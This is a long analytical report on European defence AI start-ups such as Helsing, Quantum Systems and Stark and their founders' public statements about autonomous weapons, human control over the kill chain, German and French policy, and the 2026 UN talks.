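# What the Founders of Europe's Defence AI Companies Say about Autonomous Weapons

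## The companies, their founders and the meaning of human control

European defence AI start-ups supply armed forces with AI software, drones, ground robots and strike weapons. Most were founded in 2015 or later, and the war in Ukraine turned several from niche suppliers into large businesses within a few years. Their founders talk in public about how much a weapon may do by itself, what a person must decide and who is responsible for the result. On the hardest points they often defer to governments and the law, so it is useful to know what both currently require.

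| Company | Founders | Founded | Main products | Owner or chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf, Niklas Köhler | 2021, Germany | Military AI software, strike drones | Reil and Scherf |
| Quantum Systems | Florian Seibel, Armin Busse, Michael Kriegel, Tobias Kloss | 2015, Germany | Reconnaissance drones | Seibel |
| Stark | Florian Seibel and partners (disputed, see below) | 2024, Germany | Virtus strike drone, Vanta unmanned boat, Minerva control software | Uwe Horstmann |
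| Auterion | Lorenz Meier, Kevin Sartori | 2017, Switzerland | Drone operating system, guidance and swarm software | Meier |
| ARX Robotics | Marc Wietfeld, Maximilian Wied, Stefan Röbel | 2021–22, Germany | Unmanned ground vehicles | Wietfeld |
| Tekever | Pedro Sinogas, Ricardo Mendes, Vítor Cristina | 2001, Portugal | Surveillance drones | Mendes |
| Preligens | Arnaud Guérin, Renaud Allioux | 2016, France | Software that analyses satellite images | Safran, since 2024 |
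| Comand AI | Loïc Mougeolle, Antoine Chassang | about 2023, France | Planning software for command staffs | Mougeolle |

How much a founder's promises about autonomous weapons restrict the company depends on what it makes. Helsing and Stark build loitering munitions, which are drones with a warhead that can circle while they wait for a target and then destroy themselves in the attack. Preligens and Comand AI sell decision-support software, which analyses data and proposes targets or plans but fires nothing. A promise that the product will never attack by itself therefore constrains the design of a strike drone, possibly severely, but doesn't restrict planning software.

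Some of these weapons are close to reaching troops. In *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, Höller (2026) reported in November that two German one-way attack drones, from Helsing and Stark, had passed live-fire trials. Germany's procurement office expects the first deliveries before the end of the year. In *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine*, Singsit (2026) reported that Auterion and the Ukrainian drone maker SkyFall had announced plans the same month to build drones for Ukraine in high volume at a new German factory.

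Accounts of who founded Stark differ by source and date. Lunden (2025), a journalist at Resilience Media, wrote in October that Seibel had founded it and that Horstmann's venture fund, Project A, was one of the earliest investors. According to osna.fm's *Co-Founder Slamms Peter Thiel‑Backed Firm for “Double Standard” in Army Procurement*, which draws on the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Seibel and two partners started Stark in 2024 because Quantum Systems could not produce attack weapons, and Seibel holds less than ten percent of Stark.

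When Stark made Horstmann chief executive on 16 October 2025, it described him as "a driving force behind STARK's creation and growth", not as a founder (STARK, 2025). By 2026 the company was calling him "Co-Founder and CEO", according to Eckel's *WHU's 16th Unicorn?* (2026), published on the website of Horstmann's old business school. Eckel thinks the title is defensible because Horstmann was there from the start, if only as an investor, and because a founder can also be someone who carried "founding-level risk". The wiki article *STARK* lists three founders, Seibel, Horstmann and the chief technology officer Johannes Schaback. Germany's lobbying register lists Horstmann and Schaback on the board in July 2026, but not Seibel, who is a founder on every account but has a small stake (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). It is safest to read Horstmann's statements as those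 of a chief executive and early investor whom the company has since named a co-founder.

Accounts of who founded Tekever differ less. Técnico, the Lisbon engineering school where the founders studied, names Sinogas, Mendes and Cristina. Its computer science department, DEI Técnico, also counts three founders in *Company founded by DEI Alumni achieves unicorn status*. London Tech Week's speaker page, *Ricardo Mendes*, credits Mendes alone, while Gomes writes in *The Artificial Intelligence expert who flew Portuguese drones to unicorn status* that Mendes started out with four colleagues. Only the school's list gives all the names. Nobody disputes that Mendes runs the company now.

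### The kill chain

Armed forces divide an attack into steps and call the sequence the kill chain. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) lists six steps. With a drone above a road, for example, someone or something notices a vehicle (find), works out exactly where it is (fix), follows it as it moves (track), chooses it as the target (select), attacks it (engage) and then checks what the attack did (assess).

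Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a human directing that step. A system can have autonomy at any step from navigation to attack, and few people object to it at most of them, such as when a drone holds its course in a crosswind without a pilot. An autonomous weapon is a system that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. Most of the public argument concerns selection and attack, as Metis' *KI in Streitkräften* (2024), a study from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, also observes.

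With a human in the loop, the weapon can select a target but cannot attack it until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack a target by itself while a person watches, and the attack goes ahead unless that person stops it.

Meaningful human control requires a person to have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. It has no fixed place in the chain, and someone in the loop can still fail to meet this requirement. de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, cites Lavender, an Israeli program whose operators had a few tens of seconds to validate each target it proposed. She connects it to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

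Eckert's other example is the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026. Using the targeting software Maven Smart System, the attackers struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours, about one every 48 seconds. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, which no AI program had identified as outdated. Eckert reports that in some recent attacks like these, the only step people still carried out was giving the order to strike. A person who gives that order is formally in the loop but has little way of knowing whether the information about the target is still correct.

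### Sixty seconds without a radio link

A hypothetical case shows how much these arrangements differ. A loitering munition flying at 120 km/h towards a vehicle loses its radio link two kilometres from the target. It will arrive in 60 seconds, and nobody can contact it in that time.

If the operator had already looked at the video and confirmed that vehicle before the link failed, a human was in the loop. The software then provides terminal guidance, which means steering the weapon through the last part of its flight. The operator has lost only the chance to reconsider, but this can matter a good deal. At 36 km/h the vehicle travels 600 metres in those 60 seconds, perhaps into a village, or its crew may climb out and surrender. The software may also lose the vehicle behind trees and lock on to a similar one, in which case it has in effect selected the target itself.

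If the operator had instead set only an area and a class of target, such as military trucks inside a square on the map, losing the link would change nothing, because the software was going to select the truck anyway. The human decision would have come before anyone had found a vehicle. This is an autonomous weapon, and the fact that a human made a decision does not settle whether the operator had meaningful control. That depends on whether the square was an empty stretch of front or a market town, how long the permission lasted, and how reliably the software distinguishes army trucks from civilian ones.

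Finally, suppose the software had picked the vehicle and the operator was supervising, with a button to abort. The button works by radio, so it does nothing once the radio link is lost. For the last 60 seconds, the operator has no more control than someone who had drawn the square and stopped watching.

A person's approval of an attack still stands if the weapon loses its link to the operator, but supervision ends when the link does. The munition can be programmed to break off whenever it loses contact, which preserves the human veto. But an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link, which is the commercial and military case for terminal guidance. A founder's promise of a human on the loop therefore means rather little until we know what the weapon does when the link fails.

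### German and French policy

In 2020 the German government wrote, in a reply to the Left party that Eckert quotes, that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, and that the decision on lethal force and the responsibility for it must stay with humans. In another reply, which the Bundestag published in the same parliamentary term, the government wrote that a human must always bear final responsibility in decisions over life and death.

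The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, has had a new AI concept since 9 April 2026. It commits Germany to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, and adds that human control is not the same as human interaction. This means that in the lost-link case a person can exercise control by setting limits beforehand and doing nothing afterwards, so the operator who drew the square on the map might well qualify.

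The concept also defines lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. A footnote in BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the defence ministry's public version of the text, limits the term to weapons whose primary purpose is to use lethal force against persons alone. Such a weapon must also perceive its surroundings, judge the situation, decide, act, evaluate and learn from the result, all without any human influence or control. This excludes munitions for destroying vehicles and those that learn nothing from their attacks. It arguably also excludes munitions whose operator sets an area, since that is a form of human influence. None of the munitions in the example would meet the definition, and it is hard to think of a product on sale that would.

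In the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a reply to parliament from the spring, the German government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons, and its call for an international ban covers only these. It wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control, which include the strike drones that the start-ups sell.

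Members of parliament also asked who is responsible under international law if a software fault leads an autonomous system to attack civilian targets. The government replied that it could assess this only case by case. A founder who leaves the question of responsibility to the state therefore gets little guidance.

In September 2026 Eckert's newsroom, CORRECTIV, asked the defence ministry what all this permits. A spokeswoman answered that the decision to use military force stays with humans, but that the role of partly autonomous functions depends on the individual case. The ministry gave two examples:

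1. A ship's defences may, after a human has released them, fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves.
2. Suppressive fire against enemy positions, to rescue isolated soldiers, may take place without further human interaction.

The ship example is easier to accept because missiles arrive within seconds and carry nobody, although attack boats may have crews. Suppressive fire is aimed at occupied positions on land, where civilians may be nearby, and Eckert rightly treats it as the more contentious example. In both, the human decides early and the machine does the rest, much as in the invented case, where a human sets the area and class of target. The spokeswoman would not say which steps of the kill chain a human must decide. Eckert reports that Germany took a similar position at the UN talks in Geneva, arguing that permanent, direct human control is not necessary.

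France distinguishes lethal autonomous weapon systems, which it rejects, from lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy", which it is willing to develop. In 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, ruled out any machine that would make life-and-death decisions fully autonomously and outside human control. In 2021 the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee explained that a fully autonomous system could change its own rules for attacking targets and exceed the limits its commanders had set. A system integrating autonomy may do a great deal by itself, but only within those limits, and the commander stays responsible.

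The French test thus concerns who sets the limits more than who picks the target. It can allow a project such as Pendragon, the French army's first robotic combat unit, as long as commanders define the mission. The army plans to field the unit from summer 2027, and De Roucy-Rochegonde describes it as about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones that can carry out missions in total autonomy. "Autonomy" then has a different meaning in the project description than in the ban.

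### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. At the review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

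According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia held up the first day of the UN talks by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November the delegates announced a compromise. They will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia, while the activists ABC News cites blame both Russia and the United States.

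Fully autonomous weapons may already have been used in combat. De Roucy-Rochegonde recounts that in June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed a test two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which such systems killed Russian soldiers. They have not been widely used so far.

Until at least 2028, European companies will work under national policy and the existing law of war. Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told NPR that under this law the commander must make sure that the use of force is lawful and remains accountable for it. Her reason was that nobody can hold a machine accountable, and she did not mention the company that built it.

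## Helsing: human decisions, democratic control and Daniel Ek's chairmanship

Helsing began in 2021 as a software company. In an undated World Economic Forum profile, *Helsing*, the company promises democratic governments an "information advantage" and mentions no weapons. It now makes strike drones and underwater gliders and is developing an unmanned fighter jet. In July 2026 it raised another $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, according to the OECD's *Helsing Raises $1.8 Billion to Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026). The founders' language about human control has changed much less than the company's products, at least since 2024.

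### What the founders have said

Most of Helsing's statements on human control come from Gundbert Scherf, who advised Germany's defence minister on procurement before co-founding the company. On 2 December 2024, Helsing launched the HX-2, an electric strike drone with a range of up to 100 km (Helsing, 2024). Scherf said at the time that it provided autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight".

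Scherf went further in an interview with Der Spiegel, when the Bundestag had not yet approved the Bundeswehr's purchase of the drone. He said "We do not build autonomous killer machines" and "No machine in our system makes any decision". The wording is from osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*, an undated English summary, so he may have been more careful in German. Taken literally, the second statement is false, because an HX-2 chooses its own flight path and finds its own target, but Scherf presumably means the decision to attack.

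He also told Der Spiegel that AI spares soldiers from going through reconnaissance footage frame by frame and allows more precise targeting than people manage under pressure. He called traditional artillery comparatively "blind". That is a fair description of artillery, since a shell can't detect what it is about to hit. But most drones in Ukraine have a pilot, who can watch the target almost until impact. Compared with those drones, the HX-2 removes a person from the last part of the attack.

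Torsten Reil talks more about who should control the technology. At a conference in October 2025, he said Europe needs homegrown systems so that it can decide for itself "what degree of autonomy are we prepared to accept" (Resilience Media, *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty*, 2025). He did not say what degree he would accept himself.

Niklas Köhler, the third founder, speaks about engineering and appears to have made no comparable public statement on ethics. At the HX-2's launch he praised the drone's combination of "mass, autonomy and precision". His technical account of it is still more useful than anything Scherf or Reil has said, because it shows at what point a human is involved.

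### The HX-2 and the operator's confirmation

Köhler gave that account at a press briefing. The German defence outlet hartpunkt reported on it, and UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* carries an undated English version. An attack goes like this:

1. Another drone, or any other reconnaissance, finds a target and sends the HX-2 its coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position.
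2. The operator gives the launch command.
3. The drone flies to the area and finds the target by itself.
4. The operator confirms that this is the target to attack.
5. The drone attacks by itself.

Helsing describes this as an operator "on the loop", but under the usual definition the operator is in the loop, because the drone waits for a person at step 4. Oddly, the company chose the label that makes its weapon sound less controlled, possibly because it describes what the drone could do. According to the same report, drones like the HX-2 can complete missions without human input.

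Accounts differ on what happens when a drone loses its radio link. In December 2024 the defence publisher Janes concluded from the company's information that an HX-2 without a link could still search for, identify and engage targets. New Atlas reported the same ability, along with Helsing's assurance that a human always controls "critical decisions". In July 2025 Simon Brünjes, who heads Helsing's land business and is not a founder, told journalists that a drone that loses contact aborts the attack and flies back to the last point where it had a connection, and that a human must then decide again (Resilience Media, *How Helsing Sees the World*, 2025).

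Most of this would be consistent if the drone turned back when it lost the link before the operator had confirmed the target, and carried on when it lost the link afterwards. But Brünjes did not make that distinction, and the drone's behaviour may also vary by customer or software version. For a buyer or anyone near the target, what the drone does when it loses the link is the most important thing to know about it.

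Brünjes explained why Helsing keeps the human step. He has seen targets near the Ukrainian front that were also close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wants a person to decide in such cases. He said that removing the person is technically possible, but that Helsing has decided on moral grounds not to support it. But he also said that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", because a country must not lose a war over ethical scruples that its enemy does not share.

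That is a large qualification. At the launch, Köhler described HX-2s stationed along borders as a "counter invasion shield" against enemy land forces, and Scherf spoke of protecting NATO's eastern flank, so a full-scale war with Russia is the case for which Helsing offers the drone to NATO. If Brünjes speaks for the company, Helsing firmly promises a human decision in the present war but treats that promise as negotiable in the war its NATO customers are preparing for. Neither Scherf nor Reil includes this exception in their statements.

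Köhler's plans for the software raise a smaller problem. He wants the drone to recognise a tank's weak spot and choose its angle of approach accordingly, which changes little about who decides. But he also suggested that if a crew hides behind smoke, the drone could wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. By then the crew may have climbed out, or another vehicle may have taken the tank's place, so the operator's earlier confirmation doesn't obviously cover the second attempt.

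The HX-2 drone is already in use. On 19 January 2026 Helsing (2026) disputed a Bloomberg report that Ukraine was holding off on new orders, saying that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use and was receiving several hundred a month.

### Centaur and air defence

Helsing demonstrated Centaur, its AI fighter pilot, to Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in Munich on 29 September 2026. *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026), on the aviation site aero.de, reported that the AI-controlled jet won several simulated dogfights against real pilots. Centaur is meant to fly the unmanned CA-1 Europa, which should make its first test flight in 2027, according to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).

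Helsing had staged a similar contest at its press day in July 2025. According to Resilience Media, two retired fighter pilots in flight simulators fought two jets flown by the AI. One pilot fired a missile before the AI shot him down, but the AI's aircraft dodged it with a last-second turn. Stephanie Lingemann, the head of Helsing's air business, said that no human could have calculated that turn. She added that an AI pilot can collect a million simulated flight hours in 72 hours of training, whereas an experienced human pilot retires with about 5,000 flight hours.

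These fights show that the AI manoeuvres very well in a simulator, which is also where it learned to fly, but they provide little evidence about control over the weapons. Hardly anyone wants a human to approve an evasive turn, whereas firing a missile at a crewed aircraft is a decision to kill. Centaur has also flown a real Gripen fighter, as Cliffipedia's *Helsing (company)* mentions. Saab, which makes the Gripen, said in June 2025 that the AI flew the manoeuvres in that trial and cued the pilot on board when to fire. The CA-1 will have no pilot on board, so someone must either approve each shot over a radio link or set the conditions for firing before take-off.

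Helsing's CONTRA system from October 2026 is for air defence, which can leave even less time. The German defence ministry accepts ship's defences that fire by themselves once a human has released them. If CONTRA works the same way, Scherf's claim that no machine makes any decision is not true of it, though many people who dislike autonomous weapons would not mind a machine shooting down a drone.

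### Clarity

Helsing has moved to an earlier part of the kill chain with Clarity, a platform it launched on 11 November 2026. Clarity combines sensor feeds, open sources and written reports, finds military assets in them and prepares the information a weapon needs to attack. It competes with Palantir's Maven, which American forces used against Iran. Scherf said at the launch that it was important "to connect what is seen to what is struck" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*).

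Clarity runs hundreds of AI agents, but Helsing says a person remains in charge of each attack. An operator reviews the evidence, selects each target and authorises each hand-off to a weapon. The software nominates a target only if independent sources agree, its confidence is high and an operator confirms. It also records every decision and the name of the person who made it.

On paper, this keeps a human in the loop at both selection and attack, and the requirement for independent sources is a real safeguard. It is less clear whether that requirement would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Two databases that rest on old information can agree and both be wrong, so the rule helps only if at least one source is recent. The log of names makes it easier to find out who approved a strike, but it also places the blame on the operator, who may have had little chance to notice the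 mistake. Stanciuc notes that Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force uses Clarity yet.

### How good is the human check?

Helsing has conceded that a person's approval may be a weak safeguard. In its undated ethics statement, it writes that how well a human scrutinises AI depends strongly on their workload and fatigue, the design of the interface and how reliable the AI appears to be.

Critics of military AI make the same point about automation bias, and Helsing deserves credit for acknowledging it. But it also weakens Scherf's assurances. If the quality of the check varies this much, "a human decides" means only that someone followed a procedure, which they can do without noticing an error. The factor of apparent reliability is especially awkward, because improving the product can make the check worse. An operator who has seen the HX-2 find the right tank 99 times in a row has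 good reason to look less closely the hundredth time.

Helsing advertises swarms of HX-2s under a single operator, so the operator's workload is partly a commercial question. If ten drones reach their targets within the same minute and all wait for that person to confirm, the operator has an average of six seconds for each.

The numbers need not be this bad. At the press day, Helsing's team passed on an estimate that the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. That is one every 43 seconds around the clock, but a hundred operators sharing the work would each have only 20 attacks a day to confirm. Ten operators would each have 200. Attacks also come in bursts, so operators would be busier at times than these averages suggest. Their workload depends heavily on how many operators an army is willing to pay for, and part of the appeal of a swarm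 is that it needs fewer.

In its ethics statement, Helsing names no specific remedy and says only that it has to build solutions to these issues every day. Its products give a better idea of what those solutions are. Scherf argues that software that sorts the footage should leave the operator less tired. Clarity presents the evidence behind each target. Helsing also has a training simulator for HX-2 operators, which it showed at a trade fair in early 2026. According to *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026), company representatives said that the simulator prepares operators to decide under pressure, teaches them the system's limitations and helps to maintain human control.

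These measures are all sensible. The obvious test would be to mix wrong targets into the simulator and count how many a tired operator with eight drones rejects. That count would be more informative about human control than the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop.

### Autonomy as delegation

Benjamin Tallis, whom the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Benjamin Tallis* lists as Helsing's Senior Government Affairs Manager, defends autonomy differently, likening it to a commander delegating a bounded task to a subordinate. Tallis is not a founder. Scherf says that machines decide nothing, whereas on Tallis's view a machine could decide quite a lot, provided that a human has set the task and its limits.

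The comparison is somewhat persuasive because armies have always relied on delegation, with no general approving every shot. The comparison also fits the German and French positions on human control.

But delegating to a soldier works partly because the soldier is also responsible. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, recognise that the situation has changed unexpectedly, and stand trial for what they do. Of these, a drone can only notice changes, within limits, and only those its developers anticipated. A commander who delegates to a drone therefore keeps all of the responsibility and loses the subordinate's judgement. This is acceptable if the task is narrow enough, such as hitting a particular tank within the next minute. The argument gets weaker as the task gets wider, and it does not establish how wide the task may be.

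### Why democracies should build these weapons

Scherf told a media day in Munich that Helsing was born of a belief that European democracies faced a growing threat, as Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* reports. Together with Reil's remarks and the ethics statement, this adds up to an argument:

1. Rivals will field capable autonomous weapons.
2. Whoever builds such weapons can set their limits.
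3. Democracies should therefore build their own.
4. Helsing sells only to democracies, so its work serves this purpose.

Rivals will very likely field capable autonomous weapons. The best-known case of fully autonomous weapons killing soldiers is Ukrainian, but if a drone maker in a country under attack could build such weapons in 2024, Russia and China can too. Reil's own evidence is more about the quantity of Russian weapons than their autonomy. In July 2025 he said that Russia was making or refurbishing about 1,500 tanks a year and storing most of them, presumably for use outside Ukraine. This supports buying many anti-tank drones, but they could still wait for an operator's approval before attacking.

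The builder can also set limits, at least at first. A state that buys a closed foreign system gets whatever limits its maker chose, and Reil is right that Europe would have less say. But the builder can remove limits too, and the reason for building the weapons, that the enemy has fewer scruples, also supports removing them. Brünjes gives this reason for perhaps dropping the human decision in a major war. Anyone who has accepted it as a reason to build the weapons will find it hard to reject when it is used to drop that decision.

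A country can build such weapons and still negotiate about them, as Germany does. But a Russian or Chinese manufacturer could make almost the same case for arming first, and each side's purchases strengthen the other's case. Helsing would reply that deterrence is better than hoping for a treaty, which is not an unreasonable view after the talks in Geneva.

At the press day, Köhler complained that the EU scatters its research money instead of picking champions, and Reil said that competing in military AI now costs "a couple of billion". They may well be right about the economics, but a democratic government that depends on one champion has less power to set limits and dictate terms to it, and Reil says Europe needs that sort of control.

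### Which countries count as democracies

Helsing says it has quantitative and qualitative guidelines for judging countries as potential customers. In its ethics statement, the company says these decisions are often straightforward but some need more context. The statement contains no threshold and no list of countries.

Contrary Research, an investor's research site, reports that a democracy index was not enough to decide which countries Helsing should sell to, because it missed a "gray zone" of countries. Employees discuss these cases in ethics workshops, but the three founders make the final decision. This is probably better than relying mechanically on an index, and Helsing says its process must be transparent and provide accountability. But the founders have a financial interest in the sales they are judging. Government export licences are a check that does not depend on the founders'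 judgement.

The rule is also the wrong test, or at least an incomplete one. The way a country chooses its government helps show whether voters can punish abuses, but reveals little about how carefully its army picks targets. Elected governments were responsible for both Lavender and the campaign in which the school in Minab was hit. A customer can therefore pass Helsing's test and still approve each target in seconds.

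A customer's government or policy can also change after a sale. Suppose a democratic state buys 5,000 drones that require confirmation, and two years later a new government asks for an update that removes the requirement. Helsing's rule on customers would not forbid the sale, because the country is still a democracy. Helsing could refuse on the moral grounds that Brünjes described, but then a private company would be overruling an elected government on defence. That would be hard to reconcile with its wish to give "sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions". If it agreed, its own limit would have applied only for as long as the customer wanted it. The ethics statement does not address this case, or that of a customer that stops being a democracy after delivery. Helsing could withhold updates and spare parts from such a customer, but it probably could not take the drones back.

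### Daniel Ek and the musicians

Daniel Ek, co-founder of Spotify, has backed Helsing almost from the start. His investment company, Prima Materia, invested €100 million in 2021, according to Cliffipedia, and led a €600 million funding round in June 2025. Ek told the Financial Times that month that he expected criticism but was not concerned about it, and that he was convinced the investment was right for Europe.

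The criticism came from musicians. The American band Deerhoof announced within weeks that it would take its music off Spotify, saying it did not want its music to kill people or its success to be tied to AI battle technology. The Australian group King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard left in July. In September the British group Massive Attack asked its label to remove its catalogue, objecting that fans' money and musicians' work funded lethal technology.

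Spotify replied that it and Helsing were separate companies. Helsing said that its technology went only to European countries, for deterrence and for Ukraine's defence against Russia, and that claims of its use in other wars were false.

Spotify's answer is correct but doesn't address the musicians' objection, which was that their work makes Ek richer and that he puts part of the wealth into weapons. That connection runs through his shareholding and doesn't require a link between the companies, though the amount any one band contributes must be tiny. Helsing's answer does address the fear that its drones were being used in Gaza, but it can't satisfy people who object to AI weapons as such, as Deerhoof did.

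Despite the protest, Ek was still chairman of Helsing and one of its major owners in November 2026, according to *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* (Stenlund, 2026). He does not run the company, though, and he made none of the promises about human control discussed above.

Ek's role matters to Reil's idea of European control. Reil said in July 2025 that EU investors owned 80 percent of Helsing and that the founders would never sell it to another company, though they might one day list it on the stock market. This keeps the technology in Europe, but European voters have a say over how much autonomy a drone has only through the governments that license and buy it.

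## Quantum Systems, Stark and Auterion: how much of an attack a machine may carry out

Helsing's founders promise that a human decides on every attack. Florian Seibel, who flew helicopters for the German army before he founded Quantum Systems, expects that norm to change. He told Politico in May 2024 (*Meet Germany's Lord of the Drones*) that drones which "cannot communicate back" would have to identify targets, classify them as friend or foe and hit the enemy ones by themselves. At the time, Quantum's reconnaissance drones in Ukraine suggested targets, and Ukrainian soldiers decided whether to attack them.

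He argues that democracies have fewer soldiers than Russia and China, that machines can make up the difference, that machines may decide better than people, and that politicians will settle whether a human stays involved.

### Fewer soldiers, more machines

Seibel said that democracies would need robots "to cope with our reduced numbers of fighters". If he meant that democracies have fewer soldiers than their opponents, this is doubtful when the opponent is Russia. NATO's members together have roughly twice as many active soldiers as Russia, and the European members alone have more than Russia does. The claim is truer of Ukraine, and of Taiwan, which Seibel has said his company is helping to prepare for a possible Chinese invasion. He could also reply that the number that matters is how many soldiers a democracy is willing to lose.

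A remotely piloted drone saves lives but not much labour, because it needs a pilot for the whole flight. If the shortage is real, it is therefore a good reason to let drones fly and search by themselves, but a poor one for dropping human approval, which takes little work. Even at the 2,000 attacks a day that Helsing's team mentioned, checking each target for a full minute would take about 33 hours, or four to five people's shifts. Busy periods would need several times as many people, but an army should be able to spare twenty.

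The enemy can build machines too. Seibel told Lewin (2025), in *Quantum Systems CEO Florian Seibel*, that Europeans had laughed at China's car and solar industries before China overtook them, and that they were now laughing at its robots. If he is right, Europe may replace a shortage of soldiers with a shortage of robots. In 2024 he had concluded that Europe must itself "work on war robots" so that its children don't have to fight Chinese robots.

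Anna Hehir, who ran the autonomous weapons programme at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, answered in the same Politico article that major powers had once thought they needed biological weapons to counter their rivals' programmes. The comparison only partly works, though that doesn't make Seibel's arms race a good idea. Biological weapons are hard to aim and of little use to an advancing army, which made them easier to give up. Even so, the Soviet Union kept a secret programme after signing the ban. Autonomous drones are useful, and a permitted one may differ from a forbidden one only in a software setting, so a ban would be harder to agree on and to check.

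### Whether machines decide better

Seibel also told Politico that AI could distinguish friend from foe, and civilian from combatant, more accurately than people can, and so reduce collateral damage. He explained how in Sifted's *VCs ‘all have this FOMO now’, says founder of AI drone startup* (July 2024). One algorithm is "99.9% sure" that a vehicle is a Russian tank. Others add context, such as whether the tank is driving from east to west and whether it has just fired. He said that together these give a decision "that's basically 100%". He didn't want to call this autonomy "yet", but a drone that acts on such a decision without human approval is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition.

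The 99.9 percent needs some care. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and scans an area with ten tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles. It will flag about ten civilian vehicles, as many as there are tanks. (These numbers are invented, but the problem is general: when most of what a drone sees is harmless, a small error rate produces a lot of errors.)

The context Seibel describes would remove most of these mistakes, since a farm lorry would not have just fired a gun. It helps much less in telling a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one. Both armies use and fire the same Soviet-designed models, and a retreating Ukrainian tank also drives from east to west. All the pieces of evidence can be misleading at once, so combining them falls far short of 100 percent.

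Seibel compared the doubts about autonomous weapons to those about self-driving cars. Developers of self-driving cars can count crashes over millions of miles, but nobody can count wrongful strikes as reliably, because the witnesses are often dead or on the other side of the front. Enemies also disguise their vehicles to fool the software, which other drivers don't do. This doesn't show that frightened, tired soldiers do better, and Seibel may well be right about tanks in open country, where mistakes are least likely.

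Better accuracy also wouldn't answer two objections. Hehir said that superhuman precision would call for stronger checks, because someone could use it for "targeted killings" of people with particular characteristics. The other objection is about dignity. According to a German-language paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, leaving life-and-death decisions to algorithms, except in self-defence, degrades people to objects, including enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill. Seibel could reply that an artillery shell doesn't treat anyone as a person either. That is a reasonable answer for individual strikes, but less so for the paper's main concern, which is machines killing on a broad front without human involvement.

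### "That's not my decision"

Seibel told Politico that Stark's systems would be able to operate without a human in the loop, "but that's not my decision". If the German government decided against such weapons, he said, "then they won't be used". He also told Sifted that politicians, not Quantum or Stark, had to agree on the rules.

Seibel's position is more democratic than Helsing's, at least on paper. Helsing, according to Brünjes, won't support removing the person from the decision, whereas Seibel would build the capability and let an elected government choose. But Seibel was also trying to influence the government. On the day he spoke to Politico for one interview, he was due to meet General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, to argue that the next war would be "all about drone warfare". He also said that his company would "prepare the grounds so that it is possible".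 Once the capability is in the drone, a government at war can remove the human decision much faster than if someone still had to develop the software.

Seibel's deference to the government leaves much undecided, because Germany judges partly autonomous functions case by case. In 2024 he said that there were "no clear guidelines and rules yet".

### Why Stark is a separate company

Seibel founded Stark because some investors in his drone company, Quantum Systems, objected to arming its drones. According to his account in Sifted, the German government asked whether Quantum could attach weapons to its surveillance drones. Some of the venture funds that held shares in Quantum had promised their own backers not to invest in weapons. The board discussed the request at length and had lawyers look for a "backdoor", but some funds thought the risk too great.

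Seibel launched Stark in February 2024 instead. The company could not use Quantum's technology, so it built on open-source technology. Seibel agreed to hand Stark over to a hired chief executive. Sifted's *Florian Seibel, controversial defence tech unicorn founder* (2025) quotes one Quantum investor as saying the whole process was "horribly managed". Another person close to the process said some investors had wanted free shares in Stark.

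So the division between the two companies came from the terms of fund contracts, not from a view about autonomy. The investors accepted that Quantum's drones already found targets for artillery, which covers much of the kill chain, but they ruled out warheads.

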